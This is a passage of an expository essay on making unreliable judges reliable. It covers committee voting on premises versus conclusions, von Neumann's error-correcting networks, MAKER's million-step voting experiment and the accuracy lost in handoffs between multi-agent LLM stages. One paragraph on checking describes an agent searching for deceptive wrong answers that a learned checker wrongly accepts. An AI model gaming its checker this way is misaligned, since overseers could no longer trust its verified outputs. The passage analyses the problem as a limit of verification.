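These thresholds assume that members err independently. If their errors are correlated, a smaller group loses less, because the extra voters were adding little. With a correlation of 0.1 between votes, twenty voters are equivalent to about 6.9 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to about 5.3. But specialists with the same training may share more mistakes than a mixed committee. If the correlation between their votes were 0.3, ten specialists would be equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters.

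### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, compares voting on premises with voting on the conclusion, using the example of a tenure committee whose candidate must be good at both teaching and research. It distinguishes reaching the correct verdict from reaching it for the right reasons, which requires being correct about both premises.

Voting on the premises is better than voting on the conclusion at reaching the truth for the right reasons. A vote on the conclusion does so only if a majority of members judges both teaching and research correctly. A vote on the premises would then succeed too, since each premise has a correct majority. It can also succeed when no majority is right about both, because one majority may be right about teaching and a different one about research.

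A committee can also reach the right answer by luck. If a candidate teaches well but does poor research, a member who gets both facts backwards still votes correctly against tenure. Such luck helps a vote on the conclusion more than a vote on the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that it can make the vote on the conclusion the more reliable of the two when the committee is small, its members are not very competent, and few candidates meet the standard.

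Suppose each member of a three-person tenure committee is right about each premise with probability 0.6, and each premise is true of half the candidates, independently of the other. By Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas, voting on the conclusion gives the correct verdict 73.4 per cent of the time, and voting on the premises 71.0 per cent. With 101 members, voting on the premises is correct 98 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 75 per cent. But only a quarter of candidates meet both conditions and deserve tenure, so a department that rejected everyone without reviewing them would be right 75 per cent of the time, which is more often than the three-person committee is right under either procedure.

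List has objected to this way of scoring on similar grounds. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, reply that it is enough to assume that voters are equally good at recognising true premises and false ones. This assumption excludes voters who reject every premise. But the three members in the example satisfy it, and the score still makes their committee look better than it is.

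Voting on the conclusion can be more reliable than voting on the premises, though the advantage may be very small. If each of three members is right about each premise with probability 0.8, and each premise is true of 30 per cent of candidates, voting on the conclusion is right 94.2 per cent of the time, voting on the premises 93.8 per cent, and rejecting every candidate 91 per cent.

Hartmann and colleagues also study a compromise, which adopts the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' average. In their example, three of seven judges accept both premises of a contract case, two accept only the first and two only the second. Each premise therefore has five votes and the conclusion has three. The total distance from the average is 8/7 for accepting everything, 10/7 for accepting just one premise and 13/7 for rejecting everything, so the court finds the defendant liable. In general,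 a court using this rule accepts the conclusion only if the votes for each premise, added to the votes for the conclusion, exceed the number of judges, so a bare majority for each premise is not always enough. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision*, also consider a version of premise voting that accounts for the size of each majority.

Voting on the conclusion has a much larger advantage when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. Dividing a question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole. In List's example, engineers must decide whether a space shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Suppose one of three components is faulty, and each of eleven engineers has a 60 per cent chance of sensing a fault but is equally likely to blame any of the three. A majority says the shuttle is unsafe with probability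 0.75. If they vote on the components instead, each engineer blames any given component with probability only 0.2. The chance that a majority blames the same one is about 0.035, so premise voting would almost always clear the shuttle for launch.

### What the calculations take for granted

List's example starts with the right set of premises. The imaginary drug team's set was incomplete because nobody had listed the interaction with the antifungal medicine as a separate question, and more voters on each premise could not have added it. Even the pollution panel's set is incomplete. If the experts reject p, nothing follows about q, because residents might face a higher risk of lung disease for some other reason.

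Which arrangement is better can depend on whether mistakes on different premises are independent. The same twenty generalists judge both premises, so one misreading could mislead them about both. If their majority's mistakes on the two premises always coincided, they would get both right with probability 0.7553, compared with 0.72 for two independent specialist groups. Mistakes that coincide across premises also weaken the case against voting on the conclusion. A member who has accuracy 0.65 on each premise, and is always right about both or wrong about both, recognises a true conclusion with probability 0.65, compared with 0.4225 if the mistakes were independent.

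Members may also vote dishonestly. Someone who opposes tenure because of a candidate's weak research can vote against the teaching too, so that at least one premise fails. Dietrich and List proved that if all members care mainly about the final decision and vote accordingly, premise voting produces the same decision as an honest vote on the conclusion, so it loses its advantage in accuracy. Dividing the committee makes obstruction easier, because five of the ten specialists on either premise can deny it a majority, while blocking a premise in an undivided committee of twenty would take ten members. However, a vote on the premises puts the reasons on record, so outsiders can challenge a particular step.

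Whoever chooses the premises can sometimes choose the answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract example, which a drug review can illustrate. Suppose three reviewers should approve a drug only if the liver or the kidneys clear it from the body, and its side effects are either rare or reversible. The first reviewer believes that the liver clears it and that the side effects are rare. The second believes that the kidneys clear it and that the side effects are reversible. The third accepts none of the four claims. If they vote honestly on the four claims separately, each claim loses two to one and the panel rejects the drug. If they keep the same beliefs and vote honestly on "liver or kidneys" and "rare or reversible" instead, both pass two to one and the panel approves it.

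### Reasoning backwards from an absurd conclusion

A person who follows an argument to an absurd conclusion can go back and reject a premise, but a committee that uses the premise-based procedure has to accept whatever follows from its votes. When the committee divides the premises among specialists, a specialist may never learn what conclusion their answer supports.

A lot of information can be lost. Suppose a drug is safe if and only if two premises are true, and a reviewer thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the other, so she gives the drug an 81 per cent chance of being safe. Then hospitals report liver failures that would be twenty times as likely if the drug were unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is safe falls to about 18 per cent. The chance that each premise is true also falls, from 90 to about 57 per cent, although the reports don't show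 which one is false. Two specialist groups that never see the hospital reports would go on accepting both premises.

List and Pettit's answer, in *Group Agency* (2011), is a straw-vote procedure with feedback. The group votes provisionally on one proposition after another and checks each result against what it has already accepted. If it finds a contradiction, the members decide which of the conflicting judgments to give up. The pollution panel would find that its rejection of q contradicts its two earlier votes. It could then accept q, or keep rejecting q and reconsider the particle measurements or the link to disease. A group can therefore reason backwards from a conclusion to its premises, provided that someone shows its members the contradiction.

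This procedure gives up some of the benefits of dividing the problem. Specialists have to learn enough about one another's premises to decide which one to reject, which takes time they could have spent on their own premises. Members who know what is at stake have more opportunity to vote strategically. Because they hear one another's views before voting again, their final votes are no longer independent, and List's figures for separate votes don't apply. The procedure responds only to contradictions among the propositions on the group's list. The drug team's three reports were consistent with one another, so it would not have helped them unless somebody had brought in evidence against the conclusion itself.

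## Can checking every small step make a very long piece of reasoning reliable?

A committee whose judgments clash can recheck three or four premises, but a long calculation may have a million steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that all are right is practically zero. Engineers faced this problem with the first computers, whose vacuum tubes sometimes failed.

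### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) that a network of unreliable parts can compute reliably if the parts fail rarely enough and the network corrects errors throughout the calculation. He modeled a computer as a network of switches, each of which takes a few yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output that is wrong with probability ε.

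Errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. If a memory cell rewrites its bit on every cycle and has a probability ε of flipping it each time, it holds the right value after s cycles with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With ε at 1 per cent, that is 57 per cent after a hundred cycles, little better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of each part of the calculation and feed their outputs into a switch that produces the majority value. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority switch gives a wrong output with probability

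ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If a majority switch malfunctions 1 per cent of the time and each of its three inputs is wrong 5 per cent of the time, its output is wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. Combining three such outputs in the same way reduces the figure to 1.1 per cent, and further rounds bring it down to about 1.03 per cent, where it stays. This works only if the switches malfunction less than one-sixth of the time. Above that threshold, they add more errors than they remove, and the output's error rate approaches 50 per cent over successive rounds.

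The one-sixth threshold applies when all three inputs should agree. Real calculations also combine inputs that differ, and there the errors add up, so von Neumann's full construction needed ε below 0.73 per cent, a limit specific to his design. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) reports that later researchers established one-sixth as the exact limit for three-input switches, and proves a limit of about 8.86 per cent for two-input ones. Both limits hold for networks in which each switch feeds only one other.

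Von Neumann calculated that tripling everything at each stage of a computation 160 steps deep would take more parts than there are electrons in the universe. Tripling also leaves the final answer no more reliable than the last switch. He therefore proposed a second design, in which a bundle of wires carries each signal and a restoring stage after each operation brings the wires back towards agreement. With ε at 0.5 per cent, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires fails about 2.7 per cent of the time, and one on bundles of 10,000 wires fails less than once in a billion times. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors, which von Neumann considered impractical with the technology of his day.

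The restoring stage also has to shuffle the wires, because three wires that branch from one faulty switch all carry the same mistake, and a majority vote among them can't correct it. Von Neumann warned that without shuffling, a machine could keep repeating its errors.

Errors have to be corrected throughout because later stages can't recover information that earlier ones have destroyed. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a formula by which a switch that errs with probability ε passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information that its correct output would carry about an earlier input. A chain of a hundred switches that each err 1 per cent of the time therefore passes on less than 2 per cent of that information, so a vote at the end of many such chains has very little information to combine.

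### One agent for every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied step-by-step correction to language models. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that other researchers tested earlier in 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

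MAKER gives each move to a new agent. The agent receives the rules, a procedure for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next agent. No agent sees the full history of the game, so a long record of earlier moves cannot confuse it.

Several agents answer each step separately. The program counts identical answers and keeps asking for more until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also throws out any answer that is too long or breaks the required format, and asks for a replacement. Meyerson and colleagues call this "red-flagging". They reasoned that such answers probably came from faulty reasoning, so they did not try to repair them.

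### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, above one half, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins the step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all s of them right is

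(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For a million steps with p = 0.99, this gives the following results.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 |

Each extra vote of lead makes an error at a given step about 99 times rarer, so a task can be about 99 times longer with the same chance of finishing without an error. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. For a 95 per cent chance of no errors, a million steps need a lead of four votes, a billion need six and a trillion need seven.

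The total cost still grows with the number of steps, but the price of correction at each step stays modest as long as the agents are good. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1). For a 95 per cent chance of a perfect million-step run, the formulas give these figures:

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
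| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |

### Voting on whole solutions

The vote has to happen at every step. If each agent instead wrote out all million moves and the program compared the complete lists, then with p at 0.99 only about one list in 10^4365 would be correct. Even a perfect checker of finished solutions would be useless, because it would practically never receive a correct one.

If each agent handles a block of m moves, the cost in Meyerson and colleagues' formula includes a factor of 1/p^(m − 1), because the whole block must be right for the vote to be useful. At p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves, about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000 and more than 10^43 for blocks of 10,000. The formula therefore rules out long stretches of uncorrected work, but it does not by itself require one agent per move, since blocks of ten or twenty moves would add little to the cost.

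### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of steps with known answers. The rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, made fewer mistakes per step and so needed fewer votes, but not few enough to offset its higher price. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. According to the formulas, a lead of three votes would give a 95 per cent chance of solving the full puzzle.

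The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each step, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that. One perfect run is weak evidence for the predicted 95 per cent success rate, since a system with a 50 per cent success rate could easily produce one too. But a system that made an error on one move in a thousand and didn't correct it would have made about a thousand mistakes.

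The 10,241st step needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The wrong answers came from agents that misread which end of a list was the top of a pile, so they tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14 when disk 2 was on top. In the examples Meyerson and colleagues print, two agents chose this illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions. The program counted these as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move and helped the right answer win. When Meyerson and colleagues later drew more samples, the right answer's lead kept growing.

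Discarding suspect answers mattered mainly because of steps like this. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. In one long answer, the agent tried to move a disk from underneath another, found three "legal" moves where the procedure guaranteed exactly one, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Such answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, but they clustered on certain steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two steps in the whole puzzle. They were both wrong on many more steps when the program accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding these answers reduced the number.

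Differences in the tasks probably explain why these results differ from Li and Hai's finding that repeated runs of one model make almost perfectly correlated errors. A model that misunderstands a hard question will misunderstand it again, but most errors in applying a simple rule are random slips, which a second attempt is unlikely to repeat.

### What the puzzle made easy

The agents were told how to solve the puzzle. Their instructions were to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the remaining turns to make the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. Besides these instructions, an agent needed only the current position and the previous move. Few hard problems have a known list of steps and allow the work so far to be summarized so briefly.

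Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to separate execution from insight, because testing both at once makes it hard to tell why a model failed. They add that this is the procedure models suggest most often when nobody supplies one. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the result therefore concerns only execution. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into small enough steps.

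A short computer program also solves the puzzle, at almost no cost. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but say they use the puzzle only as a convenient way to measure how many steps a system of language models can manage. They also address the objection that real projects can survive a few mistakes. They argue that some safety-critical systems can't, and that demanding perfection exposes rare kinds of error that a looser test would miss.

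Voting was easy too, because correct answers matched character for character. Two correct steps in a legal argument might have almost no words in common, so a program would need a way to recognise that they agree, and it could judge wrongly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model for this but did not test it on the puzzle.

As a first step towards harder cases, they had agents also choose how to split the problem. Some agents propose ways of dividing a multiplication into two simpler tasks, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part. With enough votes, the system solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. It beat a single agent in both cases. Multiplication has exact answers and a textbook method, so this is only a small step towards open-ended work.

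### What makes correction possible in general

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) works out when checks of any kind can make unreliable work reliable. The calculation uses odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If a checker accepts a right answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, then by Bayes' rule an acceptance multiplies the odds by β/α. Votes work the same way. If each vote is right with probability p, a vote for an answer multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p) and a vote against it divides them by the same amount, so a lead of k votes multiplies them by (p/(1 − p))^k, as in MAKER.

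In Aksu's example, an agent is right 55 per cent of the time, and each checker accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by four. An answer has an 83 per cent chance of being right after passing one check and a 99.92 per cent chance after passing five independent checks. Getting an answer through all five takes about 33 calls to an agent or checker, including the calls for rejected attempts. A simple majority vote would need roughly 950 votes to reach 99.9 per cent, and a race like MAKER's would need about 350. Using good checkers can therefore require far fewer calls than making more attempts, if one can find five checkers that err independently.

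A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often doesn't improve reliability, and neither does a vote between two options by agents who are right half the time. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any single wrong answer.

The same logic applies to problems that branch. Aksu considers a problem split into three parts, each of which is split into three again, down to four levels below the original question, making 121 pieces. Without checks, if agents are right on 55 per cent of the smallest pieces and combine results correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chance of a right answer falls below one in ten million after three levels. With checkers like those above, seven checks on each piece would give the four-level problem a 99 per cent chance of being right.

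Independence matters much more among the checks on one step than between steps. If each of N steps goes wrong with probability at most η after checking, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most Nη, however the errors at different steps are related.

As with the hard questions described earlier, voting makes an error more likely at any step where most agents would choose the same wrong answer, and in a chain one such error can make the final answer wrong. For a million-step task to have a 95 per cent chance of containing no such steps, they must occur less than about once in 20 million steps. The Towers of Hanoi apparently has none for gpt-4.1-mini, since even its most error-prone step came out right. Tasks whose steps vary more in kind and difficulty are unlikely to be free of them.

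### Checks that overlap

Checks can also cover several steps at once, which helps when an individual checker can't reach a verdict. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies such networks with mathematics developed for error-correcting codes. One example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, in which the third step wrongly states that 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1).

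Four agents each examine one step. The first two confirm steps one and two, but the other two reach no verdict on steps three and four. Another agent finds that steps one and four fit together, which confirms step four. A further check, on steps one to three together, fails. Since steps one and two are already confirmed, the fault must be in step three. A check that passes confirms every step it covers, but a check that fails shows which step is wrong only if all the other steps it covers are known to be sound. If the agent examining step two had also reached no verdict, the team would have known that at least one of steps two and three was wrong, but not which.

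This reasoning requires every verdict to be correct. It allows for agents that stay silent or lose messages, but not for agents that confidently approve a faulty step. If the agent examining step two had wrongly approved it, the failed check would have made step three look faulty even if it was sound. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik exclude confident mistakes and correlated failures from their theory, and they assume that checks reach any one step by largely separate routes. In their simulations, when many checks overlapped in tight loops, the share of unresolved steps rose to as much as 4.7 times the predicted level. Those simulations used random networks with invented failure rates, so they test the mathematics rather than a real team of agents.

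### Errors that step-by-step checking cannot remove

Checkers who share the same evidence can't do better than the best possible reading of it, and the same limit applies to Dietrich and List's jurors. Aksu derives this from the principle that processing can lose information but never create it. The same principle limits von Neumann's switches.

Checking also becomes less reliable when the agent producing the answers can learn what the checker accepts. A checker that catches 95 per cent of ordinary mistakes may catch none that an agent has found by searching for ones it misses. Aksu's formula still applies, but α must now be the chance of accepting the most deceptive wrong answer the agent can find. If α equals β, the check is worthless. Language models trained to score answers are often vulnerable to this kind of search, while computer proof checkers are resistant to it.

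Voting on steps also cannot correct a bad plan. The procedure that Meyerson and colleagues supplied moves the stack to the right peg only when the number of disks is even. With 21 disks and the same instructions, the agents could agree unanimously on all 2,097,151 moves, follow the procedure perfectly and break no rules, and the stack would still end up on the wrong peg.

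## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, each agent received the exact position of every disk, so it had everything it needed. Few problems can be described so briefly and completely. An agent that hands over a drug file or a legal argument has to choose what to write down, and the recipient usually can't tell what is missing.

Suppose a clinic vaccinates 40 people on Monday and 15 more on Tuesday than on Monday, and the question is how many it vaccinates in all. One agent reads the problem and passes on "Monday 40, Tuesday 15, find the total," omitting that Tuesday's figure was 15 more than Monday's. The next agent writes 40 + 15, another computes 55, and a last one reports that answer. The clinic actually vaccinated 55 people on Tuesday alone, so the correct total is 95. The later agents all reasoned correctly from the messages they received,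 so a checker who compared each of their steps only with the one before would find no error.

### The decomposition tax

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy AI systems lose when later agents see only the previous agent's message and not the original problem. They tested 21 open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM-Hard and MATH-500, using fixed sequences of agents. In the main version, the first of four agents lists the quantities and the question, and the other three turn that list into an answer. They compared this with a condition in which the later agents also saw the original problem, keeping the models, stages and instructions the same. They call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax.

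The largest tax was 40.5 percentage points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0 per cent of the problems when later agents could not see the original and 55.5 per cent when they could. A single agent that answered in one call solved 79.5 per cent. Three newer models also lost accuracy:

| Model (MATH-500) | Later agents see only the last message | Later agents also see the problem | One agent, one call |
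|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Of the 20 models that Bu and colleagues compared on the four-stage version, 17 clearly lost accuracy on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard. All 20 are small models that a laboratory can run on its own machines, so the size of the loss may differ for the strongest current systems.

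Showing the problem again also makes the prompt longer, and a longer prompt might help by itself. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, a copy of the problem with at most one word left and the rest blanked out. The placebo added at least 60 per cent as many tokens as the real copy, yet accuracy fell by half a point to one point. They did not run the placebo on MATH-500 or let the agents without the problem use the same number of tokens for something useful, such as a second attempt.

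The experiment also divided the work more harshly than many real systems, which pass on all the earlier answers or have a coordinator that keeps the question. On the one non-mathematical task that gave clean results, the loss from handing off work was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models.

### What to pass on, and when to show the problem again

A small change to one agent's instructions can prevent much of the loss. In a three-stage version, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when one agent had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". When the agent also had to list "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell to 7.0 points. The same addition reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of four on GSM-Hard. Writing in prose also reduced gemma-3-12B's loss, to 11.5 points without the request for relationships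 and 4.5 with it. In the vaccination problem, a note that Tuesday's figure was "15 more than Monday's" would have been enough.

This remedy works best when the relationships in the problem are explicit. The drug team's file never stated that the antifungal medicine explained the liver injuries, so a statistician told to pass on every stated relationship might still have left out the patients' other medicines.

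If only one later agent can see the original problem again, it should be the one that receives the incomplete message. Bu and colleagues tested this with a sequence in which the second agent wrote a bare list for the third. Showing the problem to the third agent recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points of accuracy that gemma-3-12B could regain. Showing it to the second agent instead made accuracy 2.5 points lower than not showing it again at all. The third agent was the better choice for all seven models on both sets of problems, probably because the second agent still had to write a bare list even after seeing the problem.

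The researchers expected a bare list to hurt an agent only if its instructions made it commit at once to an expression, and not if it could reason the problem through again. They sealed this prediction before testing it on four models, and it turned out to be wrong. The agents that were free to reason were hurt too, and more than the others. Gemma-3-12B, for example, lost 46 points at the stage that was free to reason and 9 at the stage that had to commit. The agent that was free to reason was also the one that solved the problem, so the test can't show which of those two differences caused the larger loss. But being free to reason does not give an agent a fact that was left out of the handoff, and a designer who wants to know where a system loses information has to test it one stage at a time.

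### Layers of summaries

Large teams often form a tree. Agents at the bottom read documents or run tests, agents above them summarise the results, and one agent at the top writes the answer. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models how many of the original findings reach the top.

Suppose an agent that receives b items keeps each one with probability Cb^(−δ). The constant C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly items crowd one another out. If one agent receives all N findings, it keeps CN^(1−δ) of them on average. With k layers, each agent receives only N^(1/k) items, but every finding has to survive k summaries. The expected number that reach the top is then

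C^k N^(1−δ)

Smaller batches reduce crowding in each summary, but the extra summaries exactly cancel that benefit. Each added layer therefore multiplies the number of findings delivered by C. Since C can't be more than 1, adding layers never delivers more findings.

Rong He estimated the constants from existing records and ran no new teams. In 600 runs of a research agent, the chance that the agent ever used a web page fell as it had more pages to attend to, which gave δ = 0.34. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it 57.1 per cent of the time, so C = 0.571. A third constant allows for misunderstood instructions. Runs that Cemri and colleagues annotated for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) imply that about one set of instructions in sixteen goes wrong. Each extra layer therefore keeps about 54 per cent of what would otherwise have reached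 the top.

The argument for layers is that they protect the top agent from errors. Whatever enters that agent's context stays there until the end of the task, whereas the agents below finish and disappear. If each item it reads is wrong with probability ε, it reads no errors with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). For 100 findings and an ε of 2 per cent, the formulas give these results:

| Layers | Findings expected to reach the top | Chance that the top agent reads no errors |
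|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% |

Multiplying the two columns makes two layers the best choice here. The best number grows very slowly, reaching only nine layers for 10^16 findings.

Layers protect the top agent only to the extent that the agents below catch mistakes or leave them out. The formula makes the strong assumption that they remove most errors, because it gives a summary of ten findings the same 2 per cent chance of being wrong as a single finding. If every error instead passed into the summary, the top agent would have a 13 per cent chance of avoiding errors with two layers, the same as with one. The formula also counts a single error as total failure, which Rong He concedes is too harsh.

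The claim about lost findings also has weak points. An agent that ignores a search result may have judged it irrelevant, so 57.1 per cent probably understates how much useful material survives. The figure comes from comparing search results with the agent's next message, not from reports passed between agents. The formula also assumes that crowding begins with the second item. If an agent could keep everything from eight reports but not from 64, two layers of eight would lose nothing, while a single agent reading all 64 would lose a lot. This is one author's model, and its constants may not carry over to other systems.

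Adding a layer can also save money, because a single agent rereads its growing context and its cost therefore rises faster than the number of findings. Rong He estimates that two layers deliver more than one for the same money once a task involves more than about 400 findings. Most tasks are smaller than that. In records of two coding agents, the median session took in 22 tool results for Claude Code and 40 for Codex.

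### When a long task is worth splitting

A single agent avoids handoffs, but its context fills up as it works, and it may then make more mistakes. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh these two costs against each other. They measure the cost of a step as −log(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that the step fails, so that the costs of successive steps add up. In the simplest version of the model, this cost rises by λ for every token in the context. Each step adds k tokens, a handoff note takes up s tokens, and the information lost at a handoff costs h. Using a new agent for every step is better than using one agent throughout if the number of steps L satisfies

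L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

Splitting the work pays on a long enough task because a single agent's extra cost grows with the square of the number of steps, while the cost of handoffs grows only in proportion to it. In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent reconciles a ledger. If each transaction adds 400 tokens (k), a note takes 300, h is 0.02 and λ is 0.000005, splitting pays from the 22nd transaction. Handing off after every transaction is still too often, since the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/(λk)), which here is between four and five.

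If accuracy does not fall as the context fills, every handoff does harm and brings no benefit, so one agent should do the whole task. This agrees with a more general argument that, because processing cannot create information, a single agent that sees everything should do at least as well as a team.

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, in which some entries identified earlier ones only by a reference number. A single agent failed on 2.7 per cent of steps when its context held under 2,000 tokens and on 71 per cent when it held more than 36,000. In the team arrangement, a new agent handled each group of five transactions. They measured the two effects separately, then calculated how often each arrangement should get a whole ledger right. The calculation left out percentage fees, which depend on the running balance.

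| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Team: predicted | Team: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team also got the final balance exactly right more often, by 64 to 49 per cent on the shortest ledgers and 10 to 0 per cent on the longest. The calculated crossover was at ten transactions, but the shortest ledgers had twenty, so the experiment did not test that point. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after the runs had finished. They estimated that each handoff reduced the chance of success by about 4 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 16 per cent loss to a 10 per cent gain.

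Handoffs probably lost little because the notes suited the task so well. Each note listed the balance, every open hold on funds and the last twelve transactions, and no entry could cancel a transaction more than twelve steps back. The gain came from the fresh context, so in the model, one agent that wrote itself a note and cleared its own context would do just as well.

### Which problems need many messages

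Some problems lose less than others when divided among agents because their parts depend less on one another. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) prove how much communication three kinds of task require when each agent holds a different part of the input. The proofs apply to idealised versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

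Recall needs the least communication between agents. To find the value for a given key, each agent searches its own part of the input, and only the one that finds the key has to send a message. Adding agents lets the team search a larger input without sending more messages.

State tracking means following how a long series of changes adds up. An example is deciding whether the string 11100100 contains an even number of ones. Four agents take two digits each and report 0 for even or 1 for odd, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. Combining neighbouring reports gives 1 and 1, and combining those gives 0, so the number is even. The number of messages has to grow with the number of agents because every agent's part can change the answer, but the team finishes sooner.

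Inference in several steps is harder to divide. Suppose two agents must name the friend of Ben's boss. One knows that Ben's boss is Anna, and the other knows that Anna's friend is Carl. The second agent can't contribute until the first has announced Anna's name. A chain of k such steps can need about k messages in sequence, and adding agents does not make it faster.

| Task | Messages needed | Time needed |
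|---|---|---|
| Recall | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking, N items and w agents | Proportional to w | About N/w + log w |
| Inference in k steps | Proportional to k | About proportional to k |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested these methods with Llama models that newer models have since surpassed. On long chains of inference, agents that exchanged partial answers generally did better than a majority vote among agents that each saw all the facts. On chains of only four steps, the majority vote sometimes did better, perhaps because each round of messages can introduce errors.

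The drug review was a chain of this kind, from the liver injuries to the antifungal medicine to the enzyme it blocks. But the theory assumes that every agent starts with the full question and knows which links to look for, whereas the drug team's members did not know there was a chain to follow.

### How finely to divide

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied only how many agents shared a fixed set of decisions. The agents had to work out the value-added tax on a sale, often between two countries. They had to classify the goods or services, decide which country's rules apply, find the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the buyer must account for the tax. Santos wrote 40 artificial cases with known answers and ran each arrangement five times on every case.

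| Arrangement | Accuracy | Wrong runs | First error: which country | First error: rate | First error: final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinator | 75.5% | 49 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker with coordinator | 72.0% | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

Agents given the whole task often made an early mistake about which country's rules applied. With a separate agent for each decision, most errors came at the end, when the last agent had to combine the others' results. Dividing the task among two or three agents led to the fewest errors in total.

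This pattern fits a trade-off between overloading agents and losing information in handoffs, but the pilot was too small to establish it. Before looking at the results, Santos had required a medium-sized team to beat both the single worker and the team of five by a clear margin. Its lead over the team of five was 6 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 12.5, so it did not meet that requirement. A single agent with a longer prompt, which used about as many tokens as the two-worker team, scored 76.5 per cent. The 6.5-point gap between them might also be chance.

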